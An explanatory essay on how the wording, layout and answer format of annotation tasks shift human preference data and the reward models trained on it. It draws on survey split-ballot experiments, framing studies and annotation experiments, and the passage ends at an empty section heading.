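In an invented example, annotators compare three replies to a question about a dangerous drug, judging every pair equally often. Reply A gives the exact dose, B gives a rough range with a warning, and C refuses. In 60% of judgments, annotators are asked which reply is more helpful, and everyone ranks the replies A, B, C. In the other 40%, they are asked which reply is more responsible, and everyone ranks them B, C, A.

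| Reply | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A (exact dose) | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B (range and warning) | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C (refusal) | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

Reply A wins most of its comparisons with each of the other replies, but B gets the highest reward because it wins every comparison with C. The fitted reward for B is about 0.31 higher than for A, so the model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but B won only 40% of their comparisons in the data. If the "helpful" question had supplied more than two thirds of the judgments, A would have come first. The ranking therefore depends on how much of the data came from each set of instructions, which may be accidental.

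Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the theorem. Training adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted average win rate, so the rewards must rank the answers in the same order as the observed averages do. The underlying equation comes from the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

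The same proof shows why the choice of alternatives matters. B came first in the example because it easily beat C, so dropping C from the comparisons would put A first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a case with two equally common types of user in which raising one response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

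*Distributional Preference Learning* also proves that the learned ranking still follows average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer independently. A wording that only made annotators more erratic would meet this condition, but the word "tax" would not, because it counted against one particular ticket.

Reward models trained on data from real instructions show a similar mixing effect. In the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. *Distributional Preference Learning* reports that, on prompts designed to elicit harm, a reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored a harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time. The rate was 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness half and 25% for one trained on both halves without labels to distinguish them. The two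 criteria are openly different, so this result does not show that a subtle change in wording would have a comparable effect.

It is also unclear how badly a single score fits ordinary preference data. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots from the Arena website. No set of scores fit the votes to within sampling noise, but the best set lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. Those scores rank whole chatbots across many prompts, which probably averages out much of the conflict over individual answers.

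### Better ways of combining groups

Recent theory looks for alternatives to Borda count when people disagree. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model serving several types of user should maximise their average reward. In their example, one type strongly wants long summaries, another strongly wants short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. On a scale where the strong preferences are worth 4, long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1. Standard training still narrowly ranks medium first. When medium is one of the options, the first type nearly always picks long over it and the second nearly always picks short over it, but medium wins about 73% of its other comparisons, which lifts its average win rate just above that of the other two lengths.

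They also prove that anonymous comparisons can't reveal which answer has the highest average reward. Some information about annotators is necessary, but knowing which pairs of judgments came from the same person is enough for a partial correction.

Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. They assume that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1, multiplied by a number β that determines how reliably people choose what they prefer. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than roughly 2/β of the best achievable average when β is large. For β = 5, any method can fall short by a factor of about 2.5. When training also has to stay close to the earlier model, standard RLHF can do far worse, with a loss that grows exponentially in β. Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the pairwise choice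 shares instead of compressing them into one score, achieves the best possible guarantee.

These methods address real defects, but they all take people's choices as evidence of what those people value. In the carbon example, they would treat v(g) + d(g,w) as if it were v(g). Shirali and colleagues recommend targeting the average reward, which across the three parties is 0.48 under "offset" and −0.36 under "tax". The recommended ticket would therefore change with the label even if a developer knew every annotator's party and averaged their rewards perfectly.

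## Wording effects by party, country and language in surveys

Developers who collect choices under a single wording can't tell how much of a group's answer is due to that wording, so they need some idea of when groups are likely to react differently to it. Most of the evidence comes from split-ballot experiments, in which survey researchers randomly assign respondents to different wordings of a question. A few of these experiments have been repeated over decades and in dozens of countries. The experiments provide evidence only about the first link between a question and a distorted model, because respondents judged facts, policies and gambles rather than AI answers.

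### "Global warming" and "climate change"

In the spring of 2009, most Republicans on an American survey panel who were asked about "climate change" believed it was happening, but most of those asked about "global warming" did not. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, randomly assigned each panel member one of two questions. One asked whether the world's temperature had been "going up" over the past 100 years, a phenomenon "sometimes called 'global warming'". The other used "changing" and "climate change" instead. Respondents answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted the top three points as belief.

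Among Republicans, 44.0% believed in global warming and 60.2% in climate change, compared with 86.9% and 86.4% of Democrats. The gap between the parties was therefore 42.9 points with "global warming" and 26.2 points with "climate change". Across the 2,261 people analysed, the effect of wording differed between groups by more than would be expected from chance (interaction test, F(3, 2253) = 5.32, p = .001).

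Belief among Independents was 5 points higher when the question said "climate change", and belief among people of no listed affiliation was 9 points higher, but neither difference was significant. The second group had only 212 members, so the test could have missed an effect as large as the one among Republicans.

Schuldt and colleagues also tested whether the wording effect varied with personal background, including education and ethnicity, and found no differences. Technically, "global warming" is the rise in surface temperatures, while "climate change" also covers other long-term shifts. If respondents had been reacting to that distinction, the effect should have been larger among the better educated, so the education result suggests they were not. The ethnicity result is weaker evidence because 90% of the sample was white.

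The researchers suggest that Democrats may not have reacted to the wording because they held firmer opinions on the subject, or because their belief was already near the top of the scale, at an average of 5.94 out of 7. The published figures fit the first explanation better and make the second, a ceiling effect, unlikely. If "climate change" had raised Democrats' log-odds of belief by as much as it raised Republicans' (0.66), the share of Democrats who believed would have risen from 86.9% to about 92.7%, and a sample of 803 Democrats would probably have shown a rise of that size. More than half of Democrats could also have moved up to the top answer, but 45.6% chose it under one wording and 45.8% under the other.

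A flaw in the experiment was that it varied "going up" and "changing" along with the labels. Someone who had just shovelled snow might doubt that temperatures were going up, whichever label the question used. In *Questionnaire design effects in climate change surveys*, Schuldt, Roh and Schwarz (2015) used the same question on 2,041 Democrats and Republicans in 2012 and found the same pattern. A third survey, in October 2016, dropped the phrases about temperature and asked only whether global warming, or climate change, was really happening. In *Climate Change Label Leads to Climate Science Acceptance*, Schwartz reports that the label still affected Republicans' answers but not Democrats'.

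| Share who believe it is happening | Republicans, "global warming" | Republicans, "climate change" | Democrats, "global warming" | Democrats, "climate change" | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 44.0% | 60.2% | 86.9% | 86.4% | 42.9 or 26.2 points |
| 2012 | 46.2% | 59.1% | 79.9% | 81.6% | 33.7 or 22.5 points |
| 2016 | 65.5% | 74.4% | 94.4% | 94.3% | 28.9 or 19.9 points |

(The 2016 question had a three-point answer scale, so its levels of belief are not comparable with the earlier ones.)

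The evidence for a party difference in 2016 is weaker in log-odds than in percentage points. The two parties' reactions to the wording differed by 9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4. In log-odds, they differed by 0.43 with a standard error of 0.36, which is compatible with no difference. When 94% of a group gives the same answer, so few people give the other answer that even a sizeable shift in log-odds is hard to detect. The 2009 interaction between party and wording is clearly distinguishable from zero in log-odds.

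The effect on Republicans shrank from 16 points to 13 and then 9, although a fall of that size could be sampling error. Later studies did not find the effect. In *"Global warming" versus "Climate change"*, a preregistered study, Soutter and Mottus (2020) repeated the original procedure on 5,717 people in the United States, Britain and Australia between January 2018 and April 2019. Conservatives believed in the phenomenon less than liberals did in all three countries, but the wording had no significant effect. *Shifting views on "global warming" and "climate change" in the United States* (2020), another repeat in the American series, also found no effect on belief, though respondents attributed "climate change" more to natural causes than they did "global warming".

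Soutter and Mottus suggest that the terms' connotations may have shifted. If so, a developer who measured the wording effect in 2009 and still corrected for it ten years later would have added error to the data.

### Other climate questions and other countries

The same two labels can affect groups differently on one question and similarly on another. In the 2012 survey, respondents also said what they thought most scientists believed. When the question used "climate change", 73% said most scientists think it is occurring, compared with 65% for "global warming". The difference was similar among Republicans and Democrats.

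On a third question, whether the government should limit greenhouse gases, the effect of wording on Republicans seemed to depend on question order. When the question came straight after the one about personal belief, 51% of Republicans supported limits to reduce "global warming" and 61% supported limits to reduce "climate change". When the question about scientists came in between, the figures were 59% and 54%, and the difference was not significant. The wording did not affect Democrats' answers in either order. Schuldt and colleagues advise caution because they ran several tests and this result only just reached significance (p = .05). If the result is real, an earlier item in a questionnaire can determine whether wording affects one party's answers. This could matter for preference data because annotators usually judge many items in a row.

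Questions about how serious the problem is have mostly shown little difference between "global warming" and "climate change". Gallup tried both terms in its 2014 environment poll and found only modest differences in how people of each party and ideology responded to them. In an earlier experiment by Villar and Krosnick on more than 3,000 Americans, Republicans rated climate change slightly more serious than global warming, and Democrats did the reverse. Both differences were marginal, and they cancelled out in the pooled result, so a developer who checked only that result would have concluded that the wording had no effect.

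The party difference has mostly not appeared outside the United States. In *Global warming vs. climate change frames*, Stefkovics and Zenovitz (2023) tested the two wordings in a 2021 telephone survey of about 30,000 people in 30 European countries. Belief was 0.06 points higher on a four-point scale when the question said "climate change", a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. People on the left and right reacted alike to the wording, although they disagreed about the climate itself. Of eight tests for political differences across four questions, only one was significant, and barely so. In that test, right-wing voters were somewhat more likely to blame human activity when the question said "climate change", and green voters when it said "global warming".

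Even the small overall effect may not be due to the label. The "global warming" version of the belief question asked only whether the temperature had been increasing, while the other version asked whether the world's climate was changing. Three questions differed only in the term used, and the researchers found no effect on two of them and a very small effect on the third.

The wording effect on belief was significant in nine of the 30 countries. For each of the other questions, it was significant in three or four countries, with effects in both directions. Chance alone would produce one or two per question. Stefkovics and Zenovitz found no clear regional pattern. A phrase and its translation may not bring the same things to mind, so some of the variation between countries may be due to language. A company that translates one set of annotation instructions for workers in several countries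 has the same problem.

The broadest test, *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Van Bavel and Vlasceanu, 2024), compared ten terms, including "climate crisis", "global heating" and "carbon pollution", in one experiment across 63 countries and another in the United States. The term used made no difference to people's stated willingness to act, overall or by ideology, age, gender, education or class. Bayesian tests, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent rather than just fail to detect one, strongly favoured no effect in both experiments.

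This is good evidence about the average but weaker evidence about any one country. The two experiments had 6,132 participants, and Young (2025), in *Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action*, gives 1,601 for the American one. That leaves about 72 people per country in the other experiment, or fewer than ten for each term. Young also says participants in the first experiment read a definition before answering. Because this told everyone what the term referred to, it may have removed some of the differences that a label alone would have produced.

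### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

Since the 1980s, the General Social Survey of American adults has asked whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", with the wording assigned at random. According to Smith's *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, 64.7% of respondents in 1985 said that the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", but only 19.3% said so of "welfare". The effect has lasted, and *High-dimensional regression adjustments in randomized experiments* (2016), using 28,646 responses, puts the share answering "too much" 35 percentage points higher for "welfare".

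With an effect this large on so many people, analysts can look for differences between groups, but they can also easily find spurious ones. An analyst who tests 40 traits one at a time should expect about two to be significant by chance, and could then invent explanations for them. Green and Kern (2012) reanalysed the welfare experiment using Bayesian additive regression trees, a method meant to leave less to the analyst's discretion.

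A regression tree repeatedly splits respondents into smaller groups by traits such as age or ideology, then predicts an answer for each group. Green and Kern's method adds together many small trees and assumes in advance that each contributes only a little, which limits the influence of chance patterns in the data. The trees can split on question wording as well as on traits. The fitted model predicts every respondent's answer under each of the two wordings, and the difference is the estimated effect of wording on a person with those traits. The analyst can then average these differences within any group, without choosing the groups beforehand or assuming that the effect changes linearly with income or ideology.

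Green and Kern found that the word "welfare" increased opposition to spending by a larger amount among conservatives and among people with more hostile attitudes to Black Americans. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) later analyzed 12,907 responses with 42 recorded traits using two related methods, and political views were the most important source of variation in the effect under both. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) also lists education among the traits that earlier studies had linked to the size of the effect.

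With this method, the analyst still chooses which traits go into the model and which comparisons to report. Athey and Imbens (2015) developed a stricter approach that searches for groups in one part of the data and measures the effects in another. A group that stood out only by chance in the first part usually won't stand out in the second. A developer could do the same with annotators, using half to find which groups react to a wording and the other half to check the result.

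Smith's results seem to point the other way on party. He measured how strongly party was associated with each answer, using a coefficient called gamma that is 0 when there is no association and 1 when it is perfect. In 1985 it was 0.34 for assistance to the poor and 0.23 for welfare, so the parties were closer together under the more divisive-sounding word. The two findings can both be true, because gamma uses all three answers while the later analyses of spending attitudes mostly count only "too much". An invented example has both features:

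| | Democrats, "poor" | Democrats, "welfare" | Republicans, "poor" | Republicans, "welfare" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 75% | 25% | 50% | 12% |
| About right | 20% | 35% | 35% | 28% |
| Too much | 5% | 40% | 15% | 60% |

Here Republicans react more strongly to the wording if the analyst counts "too much" answers (45 points, against 35 for Democrats), but Democrats react more strongly if the analyst counts "too little" answers (50 points, against 38 for Republicans). In log-odds, Democrats move further by either measure. Gamma falls from 0.48 to 0.36. Developers who reduce a graded scale to two categories make the same kind of choice, which can determine which group appears sensitive to the wording.

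Researchers also disagree about what people associate with the word "welfare". A common explanation is that it is a code word for race. Smith doubted this, because attitudes to race predicted answers about "welfare" and "the poor" equally well, with gammas of about 0.25 for both in 1985. He thought the word brought waste and bureaucracy to mind. In 1984, people who felt overtaxed were more likely to oppose spending on welfare but slightly less likely to oppose spending on the poor, which suggests the two questions measured somewhat different opinions. This difference was much weaker in 1985, however, and later studies did find larger wording effects among people with racist attitudes.

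Researchers can randomise the wording of a question but not the respondent's party. Republicans might react more to "welfare" because their party uses it as a term of abuse, a mechanism that *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017) considers plausible. They might also react more because they differ from Democrats in race, income or region. A reward model would absorb the same distortion in either case, but the cause matters to a developer who hopes to fix the problem by balancing the number of recruits from each party. This will not help much if the trait responsible remains unbalanced.

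### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing experiment shows much less variation between populations. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme and that nobody would die under the second with a one-third chance. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although the outcomes were the same.

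*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) reports the results of the Many Labs project, in which dozens of laboratories repeated this and other classic experiments on 6,344 people in 36 samples. The framing effect was clearly present, but roughly half the size of the original. Across the project's experiments, the size of an effect depended mainly on which experiment it came from, and little on whether the sample was American or foreign or whether people took part online or in a laboratory.

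Wording effects that are consistent across samples may still differ between people within each sample. Many of the samples were university students, and students in different countries may resemble each other more than they resemble non-students. The effects may also depend partly on people's skill with numbers. *Numeracy and Decision Making* (Peters et al., 2006) describes a study in which people rated students whose exam results appeared as either the percentage correct or the percentage incorrect. The format swayed less numerate people more, presumably because more numerate people converted "26% incorrect" into "74% correct".

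Stanovich and West (2008) found that when each student saw only one version of the disease problem, those with higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, were about as susceptible to its wording as those with lower scores. Ability helps mainly when people see both versions and can notice that they are equivalent. Annotators normally see only one version, so recruiting more able annotators would probably not prevent this kind of effect.

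Studies conflict on whether framing affects older or younger adults more. Kim and colleagues (2005) found stronger framing effects in older adults than in younger ones, and the difference went away when participants had to give reasons for their choices. Mikels and Reed (2009) used gambles with money and found that framing changed younger people's choices but not older people's. These studies give no good basis for predicting which age group a new wording would affect more.

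Language may matter too, and many annotators work in a second language. In *The Foreign-Language Effect* (2012), Keysar, Hayakawa and An gave people versions of the disease problem in either their native language or one they had learned later. The usual framing effect appeared only in the native language. They suggest that a foreign language creates emotional distance, so "die" has less force than it would in a native language.

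Less careful reading would produce a similar pattern. If some people only half understand a problem and choose more or less at random, their answers move towards 50–50 under both wordings, and the framing effect shrinks even though nobody has reasoned any better. Meta-analyses by Circi and colleagues (2021) and Del Maschio and colleagues (2022) support a modest average effect of using a foreign language on decisions. They are weaker evidence that using a foreign language reduces framing effects, because they combine framing problems with other tasks, such as moral dilemmas.

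Whatever the mechanism, the false difference between language groups could be large. If native speakers answered the disease problem as the original students did, and second-language speakers split 50–50 under both wordings, native speakers would look 22 points more cautious with "saved" and 28 points more willing to gamble with "die".

### When groups react differently

Two explanations recur in these studies, and they make different predictions about who will be affected. The first is that a word has different associations for different groups. Query theory explains Republicans' dislike of a carbon "tax" this way, and Schuldt and colleagues explain the effect of the climate terms similarly. They searched the websites of 26 American think tanks and found that nine of 12 conservative ones used "global warming" on more pages than "climate change", while ten of 14 liberal ones did the opposite.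 If such associations cause the effect, it should be strongest among committed partisans, who hear their own side's usage most.

The second explanation is that wording changes the answers of people whose opinions are not firm. It predicts the opposite pattern, with committed partisans' answers changing least. Chen, MacInnis and colleagues (2021) trace this idea through survey research back to the 1940s in *Public opinion on climate change in the USA*.

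Each prediction has some support. Morin-Chassé and Lachapelle reanalysed the 2012 climate survey and found that the label affected all Republicans, especially strong ones, which supports the prediction based on associations. Benjamin, Por and Budescu, in *Climate Change Versus Global Warming* (2016), found larger effects among Independents and people not engaged with the issue, which supports the prediction based on firmness. Both processes may operate, and which one dominates may depend on whether the word is already part of a political argument.

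Schuldt has proposed a third possibility, that some Republicans who tell a pollster global warming isn't happening are expressing opposition to climate regulation. If so, their answers reflect their policy preferences as well as their beliefs. Annotators could similarly mark down an accurate answer because it uses the other side's vocabulary.

In *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra found that Americans generally expressed less concern and less support for policies when they didn't know the term in the question. "Climate justice" generally scored lowest on familiarity, concern and urgency among Democrats, Republicans and everyone else. Although a term that nobody knows well can affect all groups fairly evenly, a term that only some annotators know would probably make their answers differ from the rest, even if nobody had strong feelings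 about it.

Most small changes in wording have no detectable effect. Between 2012 and 2018, Chen and colleagues ran 110 experiments in telephone surveys about the climate and reported all of them, which avoids the usual bias towards publishing positive results. Of 144 tests, 31 showed a significant effect of wording or order, and between 10 and 13 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Adding "slowly" to a question about rising temperatures made no significant difference, and neither did replacing "would" with "could" in a warning about costs.

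Democrats and Republicans reacted significantly differently to wording changes in 24 of the 144 tests, compared with about seven expected by chance. Some of the tests overlap, so the excess is weaker evidence than it looks, but it suggests that wording does affect groups differently in some ordinary questions. Neither party was consistently more sensitive to wording. The results for education were slightly clearer. In ten tests, wording had an effect only among people who had not been to college.

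Some of the largest effects came from the labels on an answer scale. Some respondents rated how much governments, businesses or ordinary people were doing about global warming as "a great deal", "a lot", "a moderate amount", "a little" or "nothing". For others, "quite a bit" replaced "a lot" and "some" replaced "a moderate amount". The share choosing "a little", which appeared on both scales, differed by 9 to 14 percentage points. None of these words has an obvious political meaning, and few developers would think to test them before collecting ratings.

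## Experiments that changed the annotation task and retrained the model

A few researchers have randomised how an annotation task looks or what it asks, and then trained models on the results. Unlike surveys, these experiments show how changing the task affects a model as well as people's answers. Layout and wording both affected the models, but none of the researchers tested whether either affected some groups of annotators more than others.

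### Five layouts for the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 people in the United States to label a total of 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks, and randomly assigned each one to one of five layouts. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet received labels from three people in each layout. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, so only the arrangement and order of the questions differed.

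| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

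The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the share labelled offensive from 51.6% to 59.0%. Each range spans about 0.3 in log-odds. For comparison, changing "offset" to "tax" in the carbon experiment moved the pooled choice by 0.81.

The smallest differences are uncertain. Kern and colleagues report that people who saw two screens per tweet were significantly less likely to label a tweet as hate speech when the hate speech question came second (28.2%) than when it came first (29.6%). But only about 180 people used each layout, so four people who labeled every tweet as hate speech could produce a gap that large.

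Annotators who went through all their tweets twice used each label less when it came in the second round, and Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue. In a later analysis, summarised in Beck's *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), he and his colleagues found that annotators became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as the task went on. Annotators who use fewer labels because they are tired look more tolerant in the data. If people working in a second language tire sooner, for example, a long task could make them seem more tolerant of offensive language than native speakers.

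The layout with both labels on one screen produced the fewest labels of either kind. Kern and colleagues think it is also the most common in practice, since it needs the fewest clicks. Some people may have ticked one box and moved on, although they could tick both. Others may have distinguished the two categories more sharply because they saw them side by side. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart, and they regret not testing a version with the boxes in the opposite order.

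The direction of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. In a 2022 study by some of the same researchers, people called 40.0% of tweets offensive when both labels were on one screen, but only 34% to 35% when they were on separate screens. In the 2023 study, the one-screen layout produced the fewest "offensive" labels, so a developer who used the 2022 result to correct the 2023 labels would have made them worse.

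### Whether the models learned the difference

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each layout. They used BERT, an older language model much smaller than today's, and repeated the training ten times for each layout. The classifiers learned from 2,250 tweets and then labelled the other 750.

The researchers compared the classifiers' predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. For offensive language, classifiers trained on the four layouts with separate screens agreed closely with one another, with alphas between 0.86 and 0.90. Their alphas with the classifier trained on the one-screen layout were lower, between 0.68 and 0.75. If about half the tweets count as offensive, an alpha of 0.68 means two classifiers disagree on roughly one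 tweet in six, while at 0.90 they disagree on one in 20.

Each layout had different annotators, so the classifiers would disagree somewhat even if layout had no effect. The paper doesn't report how closely two classifiers agree when trained on different people's labels from the same layout. But the four layouts with separate screens give a rough baseline, because each also had its own annotators. The one-screen classifier differs from the others much more than they differ from one another, which is good evidence that it learned an effect of the layout.

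The evidence is weaker for hate speech. Agreement between classifiers ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 and no layout stood out, so ordinary differences between annotators could explain the results. The classifiers also agreed more than the underlying labels did. For hate speech, the majority labels from different layouts had alphas of 0.48 to 0.60. Training apparently averaged out much of the disagreement between individual annotators.

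If each classifier had learned the habits of people using its own layout, it should have predicted those people's labels best, but Kern and colleagues found no such advantage. They also don't report how many tweets each classifier labelled as hateful. The experiment therefore shows that a layout can change which tweets a classifier flags, but not that the layout with the most hate-speech labels produces the strictest classifier.

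Reward models learn from comparisons as well as ratings. A layout that makes annotators stricter about everything lowers all their ratings, and a model trained on those ratings will learn to be stricter too. But when annotators compare two answers, being equally strict about both doesn't change which one they choose. The tweet experiment is therefore more relevant to ratings than to comparisons.

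### Changing only the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested wording directly, using comparisons and a learned reward. They taught people a simple driving game in which a vehicle moved around a grid, losing points for each move and gaining them for collecting coins and reaching a goal. They then asked people to compare pairs of short drives. Because the researchers taught everyone the same scoring rules, they knew what people were supposed to want, which developers almost never know about their annotators.

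There are at least two sensible ways to judge such a drive. One is by its partial return, which is the total number of points gained during the drive. The other is by its regret, which is the number of points the driver's decisions lost compared with the best possible play.

Suppose the vehicle starts three moves from a goal worth 50 points, each move subtracts one point and each coin adds one. The left-hand drive makes two moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, while the right-hand drive makes two moves towards it and picks up none.

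| | Points during the drive (partial return) | Moves still needed | Best possible final total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left: away from the goal, two coins | 2 − 2 = 0 | 5 | 0 + 50 − 5 = 45 | 47 − 45 = 2 |
| Right: towards the goal, no coins | −2 | 1 | −2 + 50 − 1 = 47 | 0 |

The left-hand drive has the better partial return, but the right-hand drive has the lower regret. Both theories use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference in scores into a probability of choosing each drive. With a difference of two points, someone judging by partial return would choose the left-hand drive 88% of the time, compared with 12% for someone judging by regret.

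Most training methods assume that annotators judge by partial return. If annotators actually judge by regret, the method will infer their preferences incorrectly. For example, if they reject a drive that collected two coins, it may infer that they dislike coins.

The researchers tried to bring people's judgments into line with one of two theories, partial return or regret, by changing the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage judgments based on partial return. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage judgments based on regret. Each group had nine people.

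The question about immediate outcomes moved choices significantly towards partial return (p < .05), although the effect was small. The question about decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly. The first result is less certain than it looks because the test counted each judgment separately, although only nine people per group made them.

The researchers next trained reward functions on random portions of each group's choices. They worked out the best way to drive under each learned reward, then scored that driving under the true rules. Choices made under either new question led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's choices did, provided the training method assumed the theory the question was meant to encourage. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a formal test.

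This is the most complete known demonstration that wording can affect a trained system. The researchers changed one sentence and kept the scoring rules the same, and both the learned rewards and the resulting driving changed. The result doesn't transfer directly to chatbots, however. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language model training relies on judgments of single responses, where the difference between the two theories largely disappears. They expect the difference to matter more for tasks with many steps.

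### A question that had the wrong effect

In a follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random tunnel elsewhere on the grid, so a bad decision could turn out well. For example, a driver close to the goal might enter a tunnel for no good reason and happen to come out right beside the goal. This was still a mistake when judged by regret. A third measure, the change in expected return, is higher when the driver gets lucky, because it includes the points gained and how good the vehicle's final position is.

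To encourage this third way of judging, the researchers asked ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Their choices shifted slightly but not significantly in the intended direction, and shifted significantly towards regret (p < .05). Ten others answered the question about decision-making, which was meant to encourage regret, but their choices did not shift significantly towards it.

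Ten people answered each question, so these results could easily change in a larger experiment. But they show that a question's effect is hard to predict, even for researchers who chose the wording carefully. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues noticed the unintended shift only because they knew the scoring rules, and a developer asking which of two chatbot answers is "better" has no such rules to check against.

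The researchers nevertheless regard wording as a useful tool. In their view, a well-chosen question changes how people express their goals without changing the goals themselves, which lets the training method interpret their choices correctly. Rewording a question also takes much less effort than their other methods, which were showing people the partial return or regret of each drive and training them to calculate it. Both affected choices more than rewording did, but training people to use partial return made the learned rewards worse, so choices that fit the assumed theory more closely do not guarantee a better reward.

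They also suggest deliberately asking several questions and keeping the answers separate. In their lottery example, a system learns from partial return that winning is better than losing, and from regret that buying a ticket was a poor decision. This is a sensible way to handle hidden context, because a developer who records the question with each answer can tell the two kinds of judgment apart.

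The argument is persuasive when people already have a settled goal, as they did in the game. It is less convincing for questions about politics or offensive speech, where people may form their preferences while answering, so a new question may change the preference itself. A question could also bring one group closer to the training method's assumptions and leave another unaffected, and nine people are far too few to detect this.

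### Rating answers and choosing between them

Developers can ask annotators to rate each answer separately or to choose between two. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) compared these formats in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They took 720 pairs of AI answers from an Anthropic dataset and recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course. Each annotator rated answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, saw the same answers in pairs and chose one or neither.

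The researchers converted each person's two ratings into a preference and compared it with that person's direct choice. The two matched 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, a preference appeared in only one format. In the remaining 12%, the person favoured opposite answers in the two formats.

Agreement between people was about the same in both formats, so neither was clearly more reliable. But only about a quarter of the pairs that produced strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. A developer looking for questions on which people's values conflict could therefore get quite a different list by changing the format.

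Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ratings and choices may measure different things. That is plausible, but the annotators didn't repeat the task in either format, and some would probably have answered differently the second time. The results could therefore reflect this ordinary inconsistency as well as an effect of format, and the two can't be separated. The researchers also didn't train a model on the human labels, so it is unclear how much the difference would matter after training.

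### Rephrased instructions

People seem to handle different wordings of the same instruction fairly well. In a small test reported in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) at the freelancing company Upwork hired 10 annotators with strong work records to judge 650 items, such as chatbot replies, under paraphrased instructions. For instance, one version asked whether a response was "understandable", and another asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend".

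Annotators gave identical judgments 78% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.80. Because at least three people judged each item, the remaining disagreement includes differences between people as well as any effect of wording. The paper also cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines reduced agreement from 0.81 to 0.72.

AI judges were much less consistent. When Subasic and colleagues gave five language models the same paraphrased instructions, kappa averaged 0.40, compared with 0.89 for repeated identical instructions. Replacing human annotators with AI feedback may therefore make wording a bigger problem.

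The human result is reassuring, but experienced freelancers may read instructions more carefully than typical annotators. The test also used paraphrases meant to preserve the meaning, so it provides little evidence about pairs like "tax" and "offset" or "helpful" and "harmless", which differ in what they bring to mind as well as in form.

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tried larger changes in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* They recruited Americans through Prolific to rate how offensive some texts were and to name the emotion in others. For each task they wrote a basic instruction and nine variations, and ten people judged each item under each version. Each participant saw only one version of a task.

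In the offensiveness task, people's answers changed significantly when the researchers reversed the order of the labels, changed their number or strength, added definitions or asked for a confidence score. In the emotion task, answers changed significantly when the researchers replaced the labels with synonyms, misspelled them or added "Be careful with your answer". At least eight of the 18 variations had a significant effect, compared with about one expected by chance. Capitalising the labels or changing a conjunction had no significant effect in either task.

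Each person judged 20 items, but the statistical analysis treats all the answers as independent, so some of these effects may be spurious. Others result partly from the design, because giving annotators more labels changes the distribution of their answers even if they judge the texts in the same way. Still, most of the significant changes involved the answer options rather than the wording of the request. This matches the telephone surveys about climate change, in which relabelling the answer scale had some of the largest effects.

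Li and colleagues gave the same instructions to five language models. The models' answers varied much more than people's from one version to another, and reversing or misspelling the labels also affected the models more.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, using the 3,000 tweets from the 2023 experiment. They had seven language models label the tweets under 12 task designs and reanalysed the 44,900 human judgments for comparison. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about six percentage points, but raised the share that the models called offensive by nearly three. Testing this change on people would therefore not have predicted its effect on the models.

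Giving the models six tweets at a time instead of one made three of them assign more hate-speech labels and four assign fewer. If the models were groups of people, this would be a group-dependent effect.

### The missing comparison between groups

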